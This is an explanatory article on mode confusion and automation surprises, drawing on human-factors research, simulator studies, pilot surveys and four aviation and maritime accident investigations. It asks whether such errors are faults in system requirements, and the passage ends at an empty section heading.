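# Mode confusion and automation surprises as requirements failures

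## Modes, mental models and requirements

Mode confusion occurs when the operator of an automated system is wrong about which mode the system is in or how it behaves in that mode. A mode is one of several mutually exclusive sets of behaviour, so the same button or lever can have different effects in different modes. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, took up the subject largely because of airliner cockpits, where they have linked mode confusion to several crashes. It also affects people who use telephones, word processors, car cruise controls and, more recently, AI assistants.

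Some engineers who study software safety claim that many of these events are faults in the requirements, the description of what a system must do and show. In their view, the software met its specification, but the specification required operators to track behaviour they could not see or predict.

### A telephone with modes

*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) gives the example of a cordless phone. The user normally answers a call by pressing the receiver button, but if the phone rings while the handset is in its cradle, lifting the handset opens the line. A user who lifts it and then presses the button as usual cuts the caller off.

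A phone button answers a call while the phone is ringing and ends the call once the line is open. If the user presses it to answer after the line has opened, the press is a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. The mode confusion is the user's mistaken belief that the phone is still ringing. When the call ends, the user experiences an automation surprise because the system has behaved differently from what they expected.

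These things do not always occur together. A user who hears the caller's voice in time may drop the wrong belief before pressing anything, and a machine that breaks down can surprise its operator without any confusion about modes. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, therefore treat mode confusion as one type of automation surprise. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, call automation surprise "an ill-defined yet commonly used phrase".

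The phone user's expectation comes from a mental model, the set of beliefs a person uses to predict what a system will do next. Mental models tend to be simple, as Rushby and colleagues point out, and they should be, since nobody needs every detail of a machine to operate it. An omission does harm only when it leads to a wrong prediction. To compare a design with its operators' beliefs, analysts can interview or observe the operators, but the results describe only those individuals. Analysts often work instead from a user model, a written or formal description of the system as its display and manual present it. Training manuals are a natural source because they are partly meant to give operators an adequate mental model.

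### The phone as a state machine

A state machine describes a system as a set of states and the events that move it between them. A simplified state machine for the phone has three states: idle, ringing and connected. An incoming call moves the phone from idle to ringing. Pressing the button moves it from ringing to connected, or from connected back to idle. Lifting the handset out of the cradle also moves it from ringing to connected.

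The user's mental model has the same three states but lacks that last transition. The user thinks lifting the handset only gives access to the button.

| Event | State of the phone | State the user assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A call arrives | Ringing | Ringing |
| The user lifts the handset from the cradle | Connected | Ringing |
| The user presses the button | Idle | Connected |

The two columns differ from the second event onwards, though the user may find out only after the third.

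Bredereke and Lankenau turn this kind of comparison into an exact definition of mode confusion. They count two modes as different only if the system's future behaviour might differ in a way that matters for safety, because an operator cannot look inside the machine. Mode confusion is possible if the machine, as the user perceives it, can do something that the mental model rules out, or can fail to do something that the model treats as certain. A vague mental model can pass this test, because a user who knows that the phone might do either of two things, but not which, will not be surprised by either. However, the user has to keep all the possibilities in mind, and their number can grow past what anyone can manage if a long time passes without an event that settles which one holds.

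### Requirements, code and faults

A requirement states what a system must do. A specification sets out the requirements, and it can do so purely in terms of events that can be observed from outside the machine. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate this with Rolland, an automated wheelchair that its user and its software control jointly. Once the wheelchair has come within 70 centimetres of a wall ahead, it must not move any further forward until it has moved back, even if the user pushes the joystick forward. This requirement mentions no program variables or internal state. Programmers could meet it in many different ways, and an observer could check it by watching the wheelchair.

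If the sensors worked but the software still drove the wheelchair into the wall, that would be a coding error, because the program would not do what the specification required. A requirements fault is in the specification itself, in what it requires the system to do or show. Rolland's sensors can detect a wall behind the wheelchair that the user, facing forward, probably does not see. A specification that made the wheelchair stop there and gave the user no sign of why would arguably have such a fault, even if the code implemented it perfectly.

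The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, distinguishes errors from failures in *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). An error can be a wrong action by a crew member or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. A failure means that a component can no longer function as intended, which has not happened in the cordless phone.

### The autopilot terms

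Most research on mode confusion concerns the systems that fly airliners. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle, which the FAA calls autothrust, sets engine thrust. Pilots choose modes and enter target values, such as an altitude or a speed, on a panel of knobs and buttons.

A climb shows how the main vertical modes work together. The aircraft is level at 3,000 feet and the crew wants to reach 8,000. A pilot enters 8,000 as the target altitude and selects vertical speed mode at 2,000 feet per minute, and the autopilot climbs at that rate. Vertical speed is now the active mode, the one in control. Altitude capture is armed, which means it will take control once a condition is met. When the aircraft nears 8,000 feet, that condition is met, and altitude capture becomes active and levels the aircraft off smoothly. Altitude hold then takes over and keeps it there, so the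 mode has changed twice without further input from the pilot.

On the MD-88 autopilot that Rushby and colleagues describe, an aircraft climbing in vertical speed mode will continue past its target altitude unless altitude capture is armed. The FAA recommends that altitude capture arm automatically.

Speed adds a complication because either the engines or the angle of the nose can control it. In a vertical speed climb, the autopilot uses the nose to hold the rate of climb, and the autothrottle controls speed. In another common mode, flight level change, the autopilot typically holds speed with the nose while the autothrottle sets a suitable thrust for climbing or descending. A pilot who misjudges the vertical mode may therefore also misjudge what the engines will do.

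A go-around is an abandoned landing in which the aircraft climbs away from the runway. Go-around mode raises the nose to stop the descent, and the autothrottle increases thrust. Under FAA guidance, the mode should engage when the pilot selects it, even if the target altitude on the panel is at or below the aircraft's current altitude, so the usual requirement for a higher target altitude before a climb does not apply.

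Pilots track modes on the flight mode annunciator, or mode annunciation panel, which displays short labels for the active and armed modes. The FAA does not accept the position of a selector switch as the only indication of a mode. A switch may show the mode the pilot last selected after the automation has changed to another. Researchers use the term "indirect mode change" for a change the automation makes without a direct command. One type is a mode reversion, in which the system returns to an earlier or default mode, for example because it cannot carry out the selected operation. In its definition, the FAA warns that crews may not expect a reversion.

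### From text editors to cockpits

The term "mode error" comes from text editors. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, mostly cases in which people had done something they did not intend. Some editors of the time had a text mode, in which typed letters went into the document, and a command mode, in which letters acted as instructions. In one experimental editor, typing "edit" in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and made the damage impossible to undo. Norman attributed the error to the person misreading the situation, since both the intention and the typing were sound. He classed slips of habit separately but thought that most slips have several causes, so a single slip could involve both habit and a mode error.

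Norman's editors did nothing until somebody typed, but a car's cruise control can act later. Andre and Degani describe an incident that happened to Degani on a rainy night. He had set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the road cleared, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and the car had no indicator showing that it was still engaged. He took his foot off the pedal to slow down on the ramp. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control resumed, and he lost control as the car sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty. In Andre and Degani's state machine of the system, this return to automatic control is the only transition that needs no action from the driver at that moment.

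Airliners acquired many more such transitions. The psychologist Earl Wiener spent three years studying crews of the Boeing 757, one of the early airliners with computerised "glass" cockpits. His *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) found the pilots enthusiastic about the aircraft but divided about its effect on workload and errors. Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* reports that the equipment worked as advertised, with high reliability, but still made possible new and more serious kinds of human error.

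The claim that these errors are "more serious" is open to doubt. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, cites a simulator study that compared crews in the traditional DC-9 cockpit with crews in the computerised MD-88 cockpit. It found no statistically significant difference in the severity of their errors. There is better support for the idea that the errors are of a new kind. The same work reprints a pilot's account of an approach to Atlanta, in which the captain turned a knob to prepare a heading for a possible go-around and accidentally pushed it in. The push switched the autopilot from following the runway's radio beam to holding its present heading. The annunciator changed from "LOC TRK" to "HDG HLD", but the reporting pilot missed it. The aircraft drifted towards the path of a parallel approach, but the steering bar on the main display stayed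 centred because the aircraft was holding the new heading. The pilot noticed only when the planned descent failed to begin.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that Norman's concept of mode error needed extending to automation that changes mode without any action by the pilot, whether because the aircraft has reached a programmed altitude or because the system is keeping it out of an unsafe condition. Word processor users got into trouble by doing the wrong thing, but a pilot could now get into trouble by doing nothing, having failed to notice a change that called for intervention. Sarter and Woods called the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do "mode awareness". They quote Wiener's remark that pilots in automated cockpits most often ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, and they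 add a fourth question, how it got into that mode.

Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots did not realize that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, and so did not disconnect it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was following procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Five knew when to expect the indication that go-around mode was available. Several entered a new flight-path target without activating a mode to reach it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods designed the scenario to probe for gaps in knowledge, so these figures cannot show how often pilots lose track of modes on ordinary flights. Pilots had trouble coordinating with the automation mainly in unusual situations with little time to think, and those with more experience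 of the automation were better at choosing suitable modes.

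## Accidents in which crews misread the automation

In three airliner crashes and a ship grounding between 1992 and 2013, the crews expected the automation to do something other than what its designers had most probably specified. Investigators had to work out what the crews were thinking from recorders and wreckage, and from interviews if the crew survived, whereas a pilot who loses track of a mode in a simulator can explain it afterwards. Official reports name causes to prevent further accidents, and the French report on the earliest of the four states that it does not aim to apportion blame.

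### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, flew into a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg in cloud. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The published approach called for a descent of about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft was descending at 3,300.

Besides vertical speed mode, the A320's autopilot offered flight path angle mode, in which the pilot chose an angle of descent in degrees. A button in the middle of the autopilot panel switched between the two. The button also changed the lateral mode, because the designers had paired vertical speed with heading and flight path angle with track over the ground. The same knob set the value in both modes, and the same window displayed it. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. In flight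 path angle mode, "-3.3" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

The crew had planned to approach from the other direction but changed the plan late, after the controller warned of a delay. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the captain briefed the new approach and correctly converted the chart's 5.5% slope to an angle of 3.3 degrees. The controller then gave the crew headings to steer. Air Inter's procedure was to select track and flight path angle before the final turn, but the captain may have put this off because heading mode made the controller's instructions easier to follow. The turn was too tight. When the captain started the descent, the pilots were still correcting it and still had to extend the flaps and landing gear. The aircraft hit the mountain 58 seconds later.

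None of the flight recorders stored the vertical mode, and the pilots did not mention it on the voice recording, so the commission had to infer it. On this autopilot, a change of mode during a manoeuvre resets the target to whatever the aircraft is doing at that moment, which causes a jolt in the control surfaces. The recordings showed no such jolt, so the commission concluded that the mode had not changed since the start of the last turn.

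The commission then simulated the descent in both modes. In flight path angle mode, even the steepest angle the window could display, 9.9 degrees, gave a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The autopilot normally keeps within 50 feet per minute of its target, so this was too far from 3,300. The simulations also predicted a small jolt as the autopilot began to ease the aircraft into the selected descent, at about 2,250 feet per minute in vertical speed mode and about 1,965 in flight path angle mode. The recorded jolt came at about 2,250. In its *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), the commission called heading and vertical speed "almost certainly" the modes in use.

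There is less evidence for what the captain believed. The commission thought it "quite probable" that he wanted a 3.3-degree descent and believed that flight path angle mode was active. He might have forgotten to change modes, or forgotten that heading mode was paired with vertical speed mode. He might also have pressed the wrong button, since an identical one, which displayed altitude in metres, was right beside the knob.

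The commission found another explanation equally plausible. The captain might have meant to stay in vertical speed mode but dialled "33" because that was the number from his briefing. If so, he made a mode error without being confused about the mode.

The commission considered a third possibility, a fault in the panel, very improbable. Eight months after the accident, a defective panel on another Air Inter A320 passed wrong values to the autopilot three times. No other such defect was identified in 1.4 million hours of A320 flying.

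The panel showed which mode was active in letters about a third the size of the digits. The mode annunciator also showed the mode and put a box around any new one for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost directly at the label to read it. Air Inter's pilots learned to check their panel selections on the main flight display. They could not do this for vertical speed or flight path angle, because the display did not show the selected value.

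The steering bars on the main display stayed centred because the aircraft was following its selected target exactly, but the vertical speed indicator turned amber about 40 seconds before impact and stayed amber. The captain noticed the speed increasing 28 seconds before impact and extended the airbrakes, but apparently did not look for the reason. He had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61, and neither had previously flown an aircraft with electronic displays.

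The commission's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) treats the excessive descent rate, and the crew's failure to correct it, as the pivotal event. It attributes the failure to poor cross-checking, minimal communication, a sudden workload and both pilots' concentration on lining up with the runway. It also lists displays that suited normal operation but could not adequately alert a crew who had made a wrong selection. The commission could not show that the panel's layout had caused this error, but it concluded that the design made certain errors more likely, particularly under a sudden workload.

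The best evidence for that conclusion came from other flights, where the pilots survived and investigators did not have to infer what they had believed. Errors of this type were common in A320 training. In two similar incidents in service, crews learned that they were in the wrong descent mode only when a ground proximity warning sounded. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with this warning system. The commission calculated that it would have given the crew of Flight 148 their first useful alarm about 18 seconds before impact.

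Certification had not exposed the problem. Observers recorded 81 crew errors during 50 test flights and attributed none of them to a misunderstanding of modes caused by the new cockpit. However, the surviving documents do not show which modes the test crews used, so the trials may have included few descents in flight path angle mode.

Within a month of the accident, the French authorities warned airlines about the risk of confusing the two modes. The commission's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) asked for unambiguous units in the panel window and for the selected value to appear on the main flight display. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an online account of the accident, explains that the window later gained two zeros, so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute reads "-3300". The main display now also shows the selected value.

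Training and rostering also changed. In *Steps Taken and Additional Recommendations* (1993), the commission noted that the pilots' A320 course had concentrated on automatic approaches and system failures and paid less attention to the type of approach they flew at Strasbourg. It recommended more practice in that type of approach and training in crew coordination. In April 1992, Air Inter stopped pairing pilots who were both new to the A320, which for most pilots meant having fewer than 300 hours on the aircraft.

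### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R flying from Taipei, crashed while landing at Nagoya. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network's accident database.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he accidentally triggered the go lever, a switch on the thrust levers that selects go-around mode, at about 1,000 feet. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode, but it remained engaged. The crew then switched on the autopilots and tried to continue the landing, while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward on the captain's instructions.

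Two sets of surfaces on the tail control an A300's pitch. The control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the much larger horizontal stabiliser. The trim system, which the autopilot can operate, tilts the stabiliser to relieve steady loads. In go-around mode the autopilot was commanding a climb. Pushing on the wheel lowered the elevators but did not disconnect the autopilot or cancel its trim commands, so the autopilot compensated by tilting the stabiliser nose-up until it reached its limit.

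The aircraft was badly out of trim and flying slowly. An automatic protection against stalling then increased thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took the controls, decided that he could not land and began a go-around. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and hit the ground.

The captain had recognised go-around mode, so the crew's misunderstanding was mainly about what the mode would do. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) found that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change or what would happen if they overrode the autopilot. This, too, is partly inference, because both pilots died, but it fits what they did, since a crew who knew that the autopilot was trimming against them would have had little reason to keep pushing.

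A manual for the A300-600 did include a caution that overriding the autopilot in pitch does not cancel its trim commands, and that this could be dangerous in landing and go-around modes. After the accident, Japan's aviation authority pointed out that caution to another operator, Japan Air System. But the investigators found the descriptions in Airbus's crew operating manual unclear, and thought this had contributed to the pilots' poor understanding.

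No display or alarm directly warned the crew that the stabiliser was moving out of trim. The mode annunciator could at most show that go-around mode was engaged, so the crew had to work out the effect on the stabiliser themselves. The control wheel's strong resistance was a physical cue, but the first officer kept pushing against it.

The commission listed twelve factors that had led to the accident alone or in combination. Several concerned the crew. The captain took over late and misjudged the situation, and the two pilots coordinated badly. The full *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) describes how the captain gave so many instructions that the first officer, who was supposed to be flying, lost the initiative. The captain also neglected his own job of monitoring and did not call out that the aircraft had become too slow and too high.

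The aircraft's design also contributed. A pilot could hit the go lever by accident while moving the thrust levers normally, and the stall protection made recovery harder once the stabiliser was out of position. Airbus had already designed a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. It had classed the modification as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet modified this aircraft.

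Regulators acted on the modification within months. Taiwan's authorities told China Airlines to complete it promptly, and the airline had done so by 7 September 1994. France ordered it in August with a 24-month deadline, while the FAA gave American operators 60 days from November. The Japanese commission went further and asked for an autopilot that pilots could safely override at any altitude, a warning of abnormal stabiliser movement, and clearer manuals.

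It also recommended more training in mode changes and manual overrides, but doubted that training would be enough, because "there is a limit to how thoroughly a crew can be taught" to handle rare functions in an emergency. It therefore asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the design with human behaviour under stress in mind.

### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground near Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995, about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million in its accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

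The ship's autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver, which allowed it to correct for sideways drift caused by wind and current. Soon after departure, the receiver lost its signal because the antenna cable had come apart. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed, without accounting for drift.

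The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot, along with status bits that marked them as invalid. The NTSB (1997) explained in a letter of recommendation that the autopilot's software was not designed to detect either the change of mode or the invalid status. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimated positions as though they had come from satellites. Wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship steadily off course for more than a day, while the bridge equipment still showed it on its planned track.

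After a brief audible alarm, the receiver's own small screen displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which indicated that it had no satellite solution. An officer who saw and understood those letters would have had reason to distrust the ship's position. But the officers believed they were following a satellite-guided track, and the displays they relied on for navigation gave the same impression.

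In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the ship's operator, Majesty Cruise Line, the NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause. It also faulted the company's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. Its recommendations covered training in automated bridges and checking a ship's position against more than one source. The second officer had other evidence, so the receiver alone cannot explain the grounding. But because the displayed position was false, he had to doubt a system that appeared to be working.

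### San Francisco, 2013

Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) records that three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people, including crew, were seriously injured. All four pilots survived, so investigators could ask them what they had expected.

The captain at the controls was an experienced A320 pilot with only 33 hours on the 777. The pilot monitoring him had 3,200 hours on the 777 but had only just qualified as an instructor, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, a news report on the NTSB's board meeting.

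The aircraft was too high on a clear-weather approach, and the captain selected flight level change mode to bring it down. The target altitude on the panel was set for a possible go-around and was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD mode. In HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the thrust levers where the pilot put them and does not control airspeed. The captain believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly.

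The crew came close to restoring speed control without knowing it. Each pilot had a switch for a flight director, the system that displays steering guidance. On the 777, the autothrottle returns to speed mode if the autopilot and both flight directors are off. The captain called for his flight director to be switched off, but the two flight directors were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have gone into speed mode and controlled the airspeed, according to slides the NTSB presented at its meeting.

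The slides describe turning both flight directors off and then one back on as an informal practice that pilots used on circling approaches but not on visual approaches like this one. Boeing's operating and training manuals for the 777 did not mention it, so a pilot could know the steps without knowing that they reset the autothrottle.

The mode annunciator and airspeed display correctly showed HOLD and the aircraft slowing, respectively, but neither pilot reacted in time. The aircraft passed through the normal three-degree approach path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines still at idle. The crew omitted the callouts expected at that height. By the time the instructor called out the speed and added thrust, the aircraft was at 90 feet and 110 knots.

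The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the captain's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to go around. The contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The NTSB concluded that this had made mode error more likely. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said in a statement reprinted by World Airline News that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted".

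At the board meeting, board member Robert Sumwalt and senior investigator Roger Cox also disagreed over how unusual the crew's misunderstanding was. Sumwalt said that other 777 operators had told him their pilots did not understand HOLD well. Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic on all its widebody aircraft since the 767 entered service in the early 1980s. The two statements, as AIN reports them, are compatible. The logic seldom led to a crash in thirty years of service, but pilots could have misunderstood it throughout that time and noticed their speed by other means.

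The NTSB treated the accident as a problem of design as well as airmanship. It recommended better training and documentation on the 777's autothrottle and more manual flying by Asiana's pilots. It also asked the FAA to review how the aircraft's automation controls airspeed, and called for work on alerts that would warn crews about low speed earlier.

### How the four cases differ

The evidence about what each crew believed varies in quality, and so does the part played by the displays.

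| Accident | Crew's likely belief | Actual behaviour | Basis for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | The autopilot would descend at 3.3 degrees | It descended at 3,300 feet per minute | Inferred from simulation and the recorded briefing |
| Nagoya | Pushing the wheel would return the aircraft to its approach path | The autopilot trimmed nose-up against the push | Inferred from recorded speech and control movements |
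| Royal Majesty | The ship was on a satellite-guided track | It was drifting while the receiver estimated its position | Officers' accounts and actions |
| San Francisco | The autothrottle would maintain speed | It left the engines at idle | Pilots' accounts and flight data |

Only the Royal Majesty's bridge displays were wrong about what the crew most needed to know, which was the ship's position. The letters on the GPS receiver were accurate, but an officer could have studied the bridge displays closely and still believed that the ship was on course.

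At Strasbourg and San Francisco, the displays showed the correct mode, but the crews did not take it in. Strasbourg is the less clear example, because the selection window used almost the same digits for two very different descents and the main display left out the selected value. The Asiana crew at San Francisco had an airspeed display with no such ambiguity, which makes their monitoring harder to excuse. At Nagoya, any go-around label would also have been accurate, but it could not have shown the pilots that the stabiliser was moving against them.

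The San Francisco crash is the clearest case of a crew not being properly taught a rule, because the manuals never mentioned how switching off both flight directors affected the autothrottle. At Nagoya, the written rule was unclear and the pilots had not understood it. No comparable gap in the manuals emerged at Strasbourg, where the captain had converted the slope correctly and the airline had a procedure for selecting the right mode. A larger mode label might have helped him. It would have helped the San Francisco captain less, because he could have read "HOLD" and still expected the autothrottle to protect his speed.

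## Why a misread mode is called a requirements fault

Investigators of these four accidents criticised both the crews and the design. The claim that a misread mode is a requirements fault goes further. It rests on four premises:

1. The software met its specification.
2. The specification left out something the operator needed to see or predict.
3. Trained operators repeatedly make the same error with the same design.
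4. Changing the specification removes the error.

If many trained people misread the mode of software that met its specification, a coding error is ruled out and one person's carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The specification is then the most likely source of the mistake, and the best confirmation would be a change to it that made the mistake disappear.

*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues in software safety engineer Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, describes an early case. Pilots had reported the same error many times to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's collection of incident reports. Leveson and Palmer (1997) modelled the relevant part of the flight control software and traced the error to what Rodriguez and colleagues call "a software requirements flaw".

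Other researchers accept much of this but place the fault elsewhere. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination between crews and automation. It rejects both "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations and calls for design, training, procedures and certification to change together. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann concentrate on the interface. They argue that a machine may behave acceptably while its display and manual give users too little information to predict its next mode.

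Calling a misread mode a requirements fault does not commit anyone to rewriting the software. Leveson and Palmer thought their analysis could lead to new training or a better interface as well as redesigned automation. Leveson also co-wrote a later paper, *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), which traces mode confusion to "inaccurate mental models". That is consistent with calling it a requirements fault if the models are inaccurate because of a poor specification.

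### Whether the software met its specification

Designers often defend the automation after a breakdown between it and the crew. Woods and Sarter paraphrase some designers as saying that the system had "performed as designed", and others as saying that it was logical and some people just did not understand it. Leveson's group treats this defence as the first step towards finding a fault in the requirements.

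Investigators can test the premise against recordings and wreckage after an accident, as the French commission did when it considered a defective panel at Strasbourg, but usually nobody tests it after an ordinary surprise. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed questionnaires from 200 Dutch airline pilots, 180 of whom described their most recent surprise. In 63% of these events, the pilot named a system malfunction as one of the causes. Taken literally, these answers would mean that the software or equipment had failed in most of the events.

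De Boer and Dekker argue that, because certification standards are so demanding, the pilots had probably misunderstood a system that was working. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the general reliability of aircraft and did not check what happened on the flights. They also used certification to dismiss the possibility that the design was wrong. That inference is weaker because, according to the requirements argument, a certified design can still mislead pilots, even though certification is good evidence that the equipment was not broken.

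### What the specification left out

Rodriguez and colleagues give a detailed example of an omission. They used the pilot's guide for the MD-11 to model a flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a programmed route. In their model, the aircraft is descending towards an altitude below which a speed limit applies. If it is still going too fast 750 feet above that altitude, the automation levels it off. The automation resumes the descent once the speed has fallen to three knots below the limit.

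The mode annunciator stays the same throughout, so nothing shows the pilot that the automation has changed mode. The pilot sees only a message on another screen that the aircraft has exceeded the speed limit. A programmer could implement every transition correctly and still leave the pilot wondering why the aircraft had levelled off. Rodriguez and colleagues invented much of the logic, so the example illustrates how a specification can omit something important but is not evidence about any real airliner.

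Sarter and Woods asked pilots of a real aircraft, the Boeing 737-300, to describe specific surprises. They sent questionnaires to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. In 28 reports, the mode changed without the pilot commanding it. The most common change was a reversion from vertical speed mode to level change mode, which happened when too steep a climb or descent took the airspeed out of range. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically, and pilots found such changes hard to follow on the displays. Another 38 reports concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer works out the descent path. Pilots could not picture the calculated path, so they sometimes could not anticipate what the aircraft would do.

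An omission is a fault only if the specification should have covered the missing item. One basis for saying it should have is the FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard, which calls for enough information to keep users informed of a system's "operating mode, intent, function, and output". Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher and pilot, asks for more in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*. He wants systems to indicate their present state, any transition about to happen, and any missing condition that will prevent an expected transition.

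Neither source specifies how much an operator needs to know. Rodriguez and colleagues note that pilots should not have to know every internal control mode, and they leave it to human factors experts to decide which ones matter. The second premise therefore depends on a judgement about what an operator needs for a particular task, and competent reviewers could disagree about it.

### Whether trained pilots repeat the same errors

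Sarter and Woods also asked the 737 pilots to rate two statements. Among those with fewer than 1,200 hours of airline flying on the aircraft, 79% agreed that its automation still surprised them. The second statement was that there were still modes and features they did not understand. Only 28% of the less experienced pilots disagreed, compared with 67% of those with 1,200 hours or more. Experience seems to help, but a third of the experienced pilots still did not claim to understand everything. Only 15% of the pilots who received the questionnaire returned it, and those with problems to report may have been more likely to reply.

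Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered routine tasks, but late in their training they had the same kinds of difficulty that airline pilots had described in the survey.

Putting several pilots in the same situation tests the premise better. Sarter and Woods tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. On the 737-300, approach mode will not start a descent unless the pilot first selects a lower altitude on the autopilot panel. Five of the experienced pilots and three of the other six engaged the mode without doing so, and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

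Many pilots also did not know how to leave approach mode once it was following the runway's radio beams, which a pilot might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Only three could name all three ways to do it, and seven could not name any. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. When so many people make the same wrong guess about a button, the design is a more likely cause than their individual failings.

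Five of the six newly trained pilots forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did, once each. Practice may be enough to deal with an error like this.

In another simulator study, *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (2007) recreated the confusion suspected at Strasbourg. Airline pilots commanded flight path angle mode during an approach, but an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to descend much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this before the aircraft was well off its intended path. Because the experimenter made the wrong selection, the study measures how well pilots notice an error, not how often they make one.

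The surveys cover far more pilots but are less specific. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation (BASI), then Australia's accident investigator, distributed 5,023 questionnaires through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and received 1,268 replies from pilots of several Airbus, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas types. BASI's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement.

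| Statement, in shortened form | Pilots who agreed |
|---|---|
| I have inadvertently selected the wrong mode | 73% |
| Some things about the automation still surprise me | 61% |
| Modes can change without adequate indication | 31% |
| I worry that the automation is doing something I don't know about | 21% |
| There are some modes I still don't understand | 15% |
| There are too many modes | 9% |

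The first two figures are weaker evidence of mode confusion than they seem, though later papers often cite them for it. A pilot who had selected the wrong mode once in a career could agree with the first statement, even if he had understood the modes and simply pressed the wrong button. The 31% who said modes could change without adequate indication are more relevant, because they were describing an omission in the design.

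BASI also asked pilots to describe a time when they had difficulty with modes, and 338 did so. In 28% of these accounts, BASI identified ignorance of how a mode worked, poor training or difficulty in learning. In 21%, it identified reversions, uncommanded changes or poor annunciation. Gaps in pilots' knowledge came up more often than problems with the displays, but such gaps can also be a design problem if a system is too complicated to learn in the time available.

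Incident reports are harder still to interpret. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an MIT study that found 184 incidents in NASA's reporting system attributed to mode awareness problems. The figure does not account for the number of flights, so it is not a rate. According to Sarter and Woods, the system's reports also cover only incidents serious enough to threaten safety. Nor does the total show how many of the 184 crews made the same error on the same type of aircraft.

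The Dutch survey comes closest to measuring how often surprises occur. De Boer and Hurts (2017) use it in *Automation surprise* to estimate that a pilot experiences about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. De Boer and Dekker report that the aircraft did not enter an undesired state in 90% of the events, and that only one event caused damage. The participants were volunteers and could report only surprises they had noticed.

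Most of the support for the third premise comes from the simulator experiments, which involved only 32 pilots. The surveys show that surprise is common across airlines and aircraft types, but not that pilots repeat particular errors with particular designs.

### Whether a changed specification removes the error

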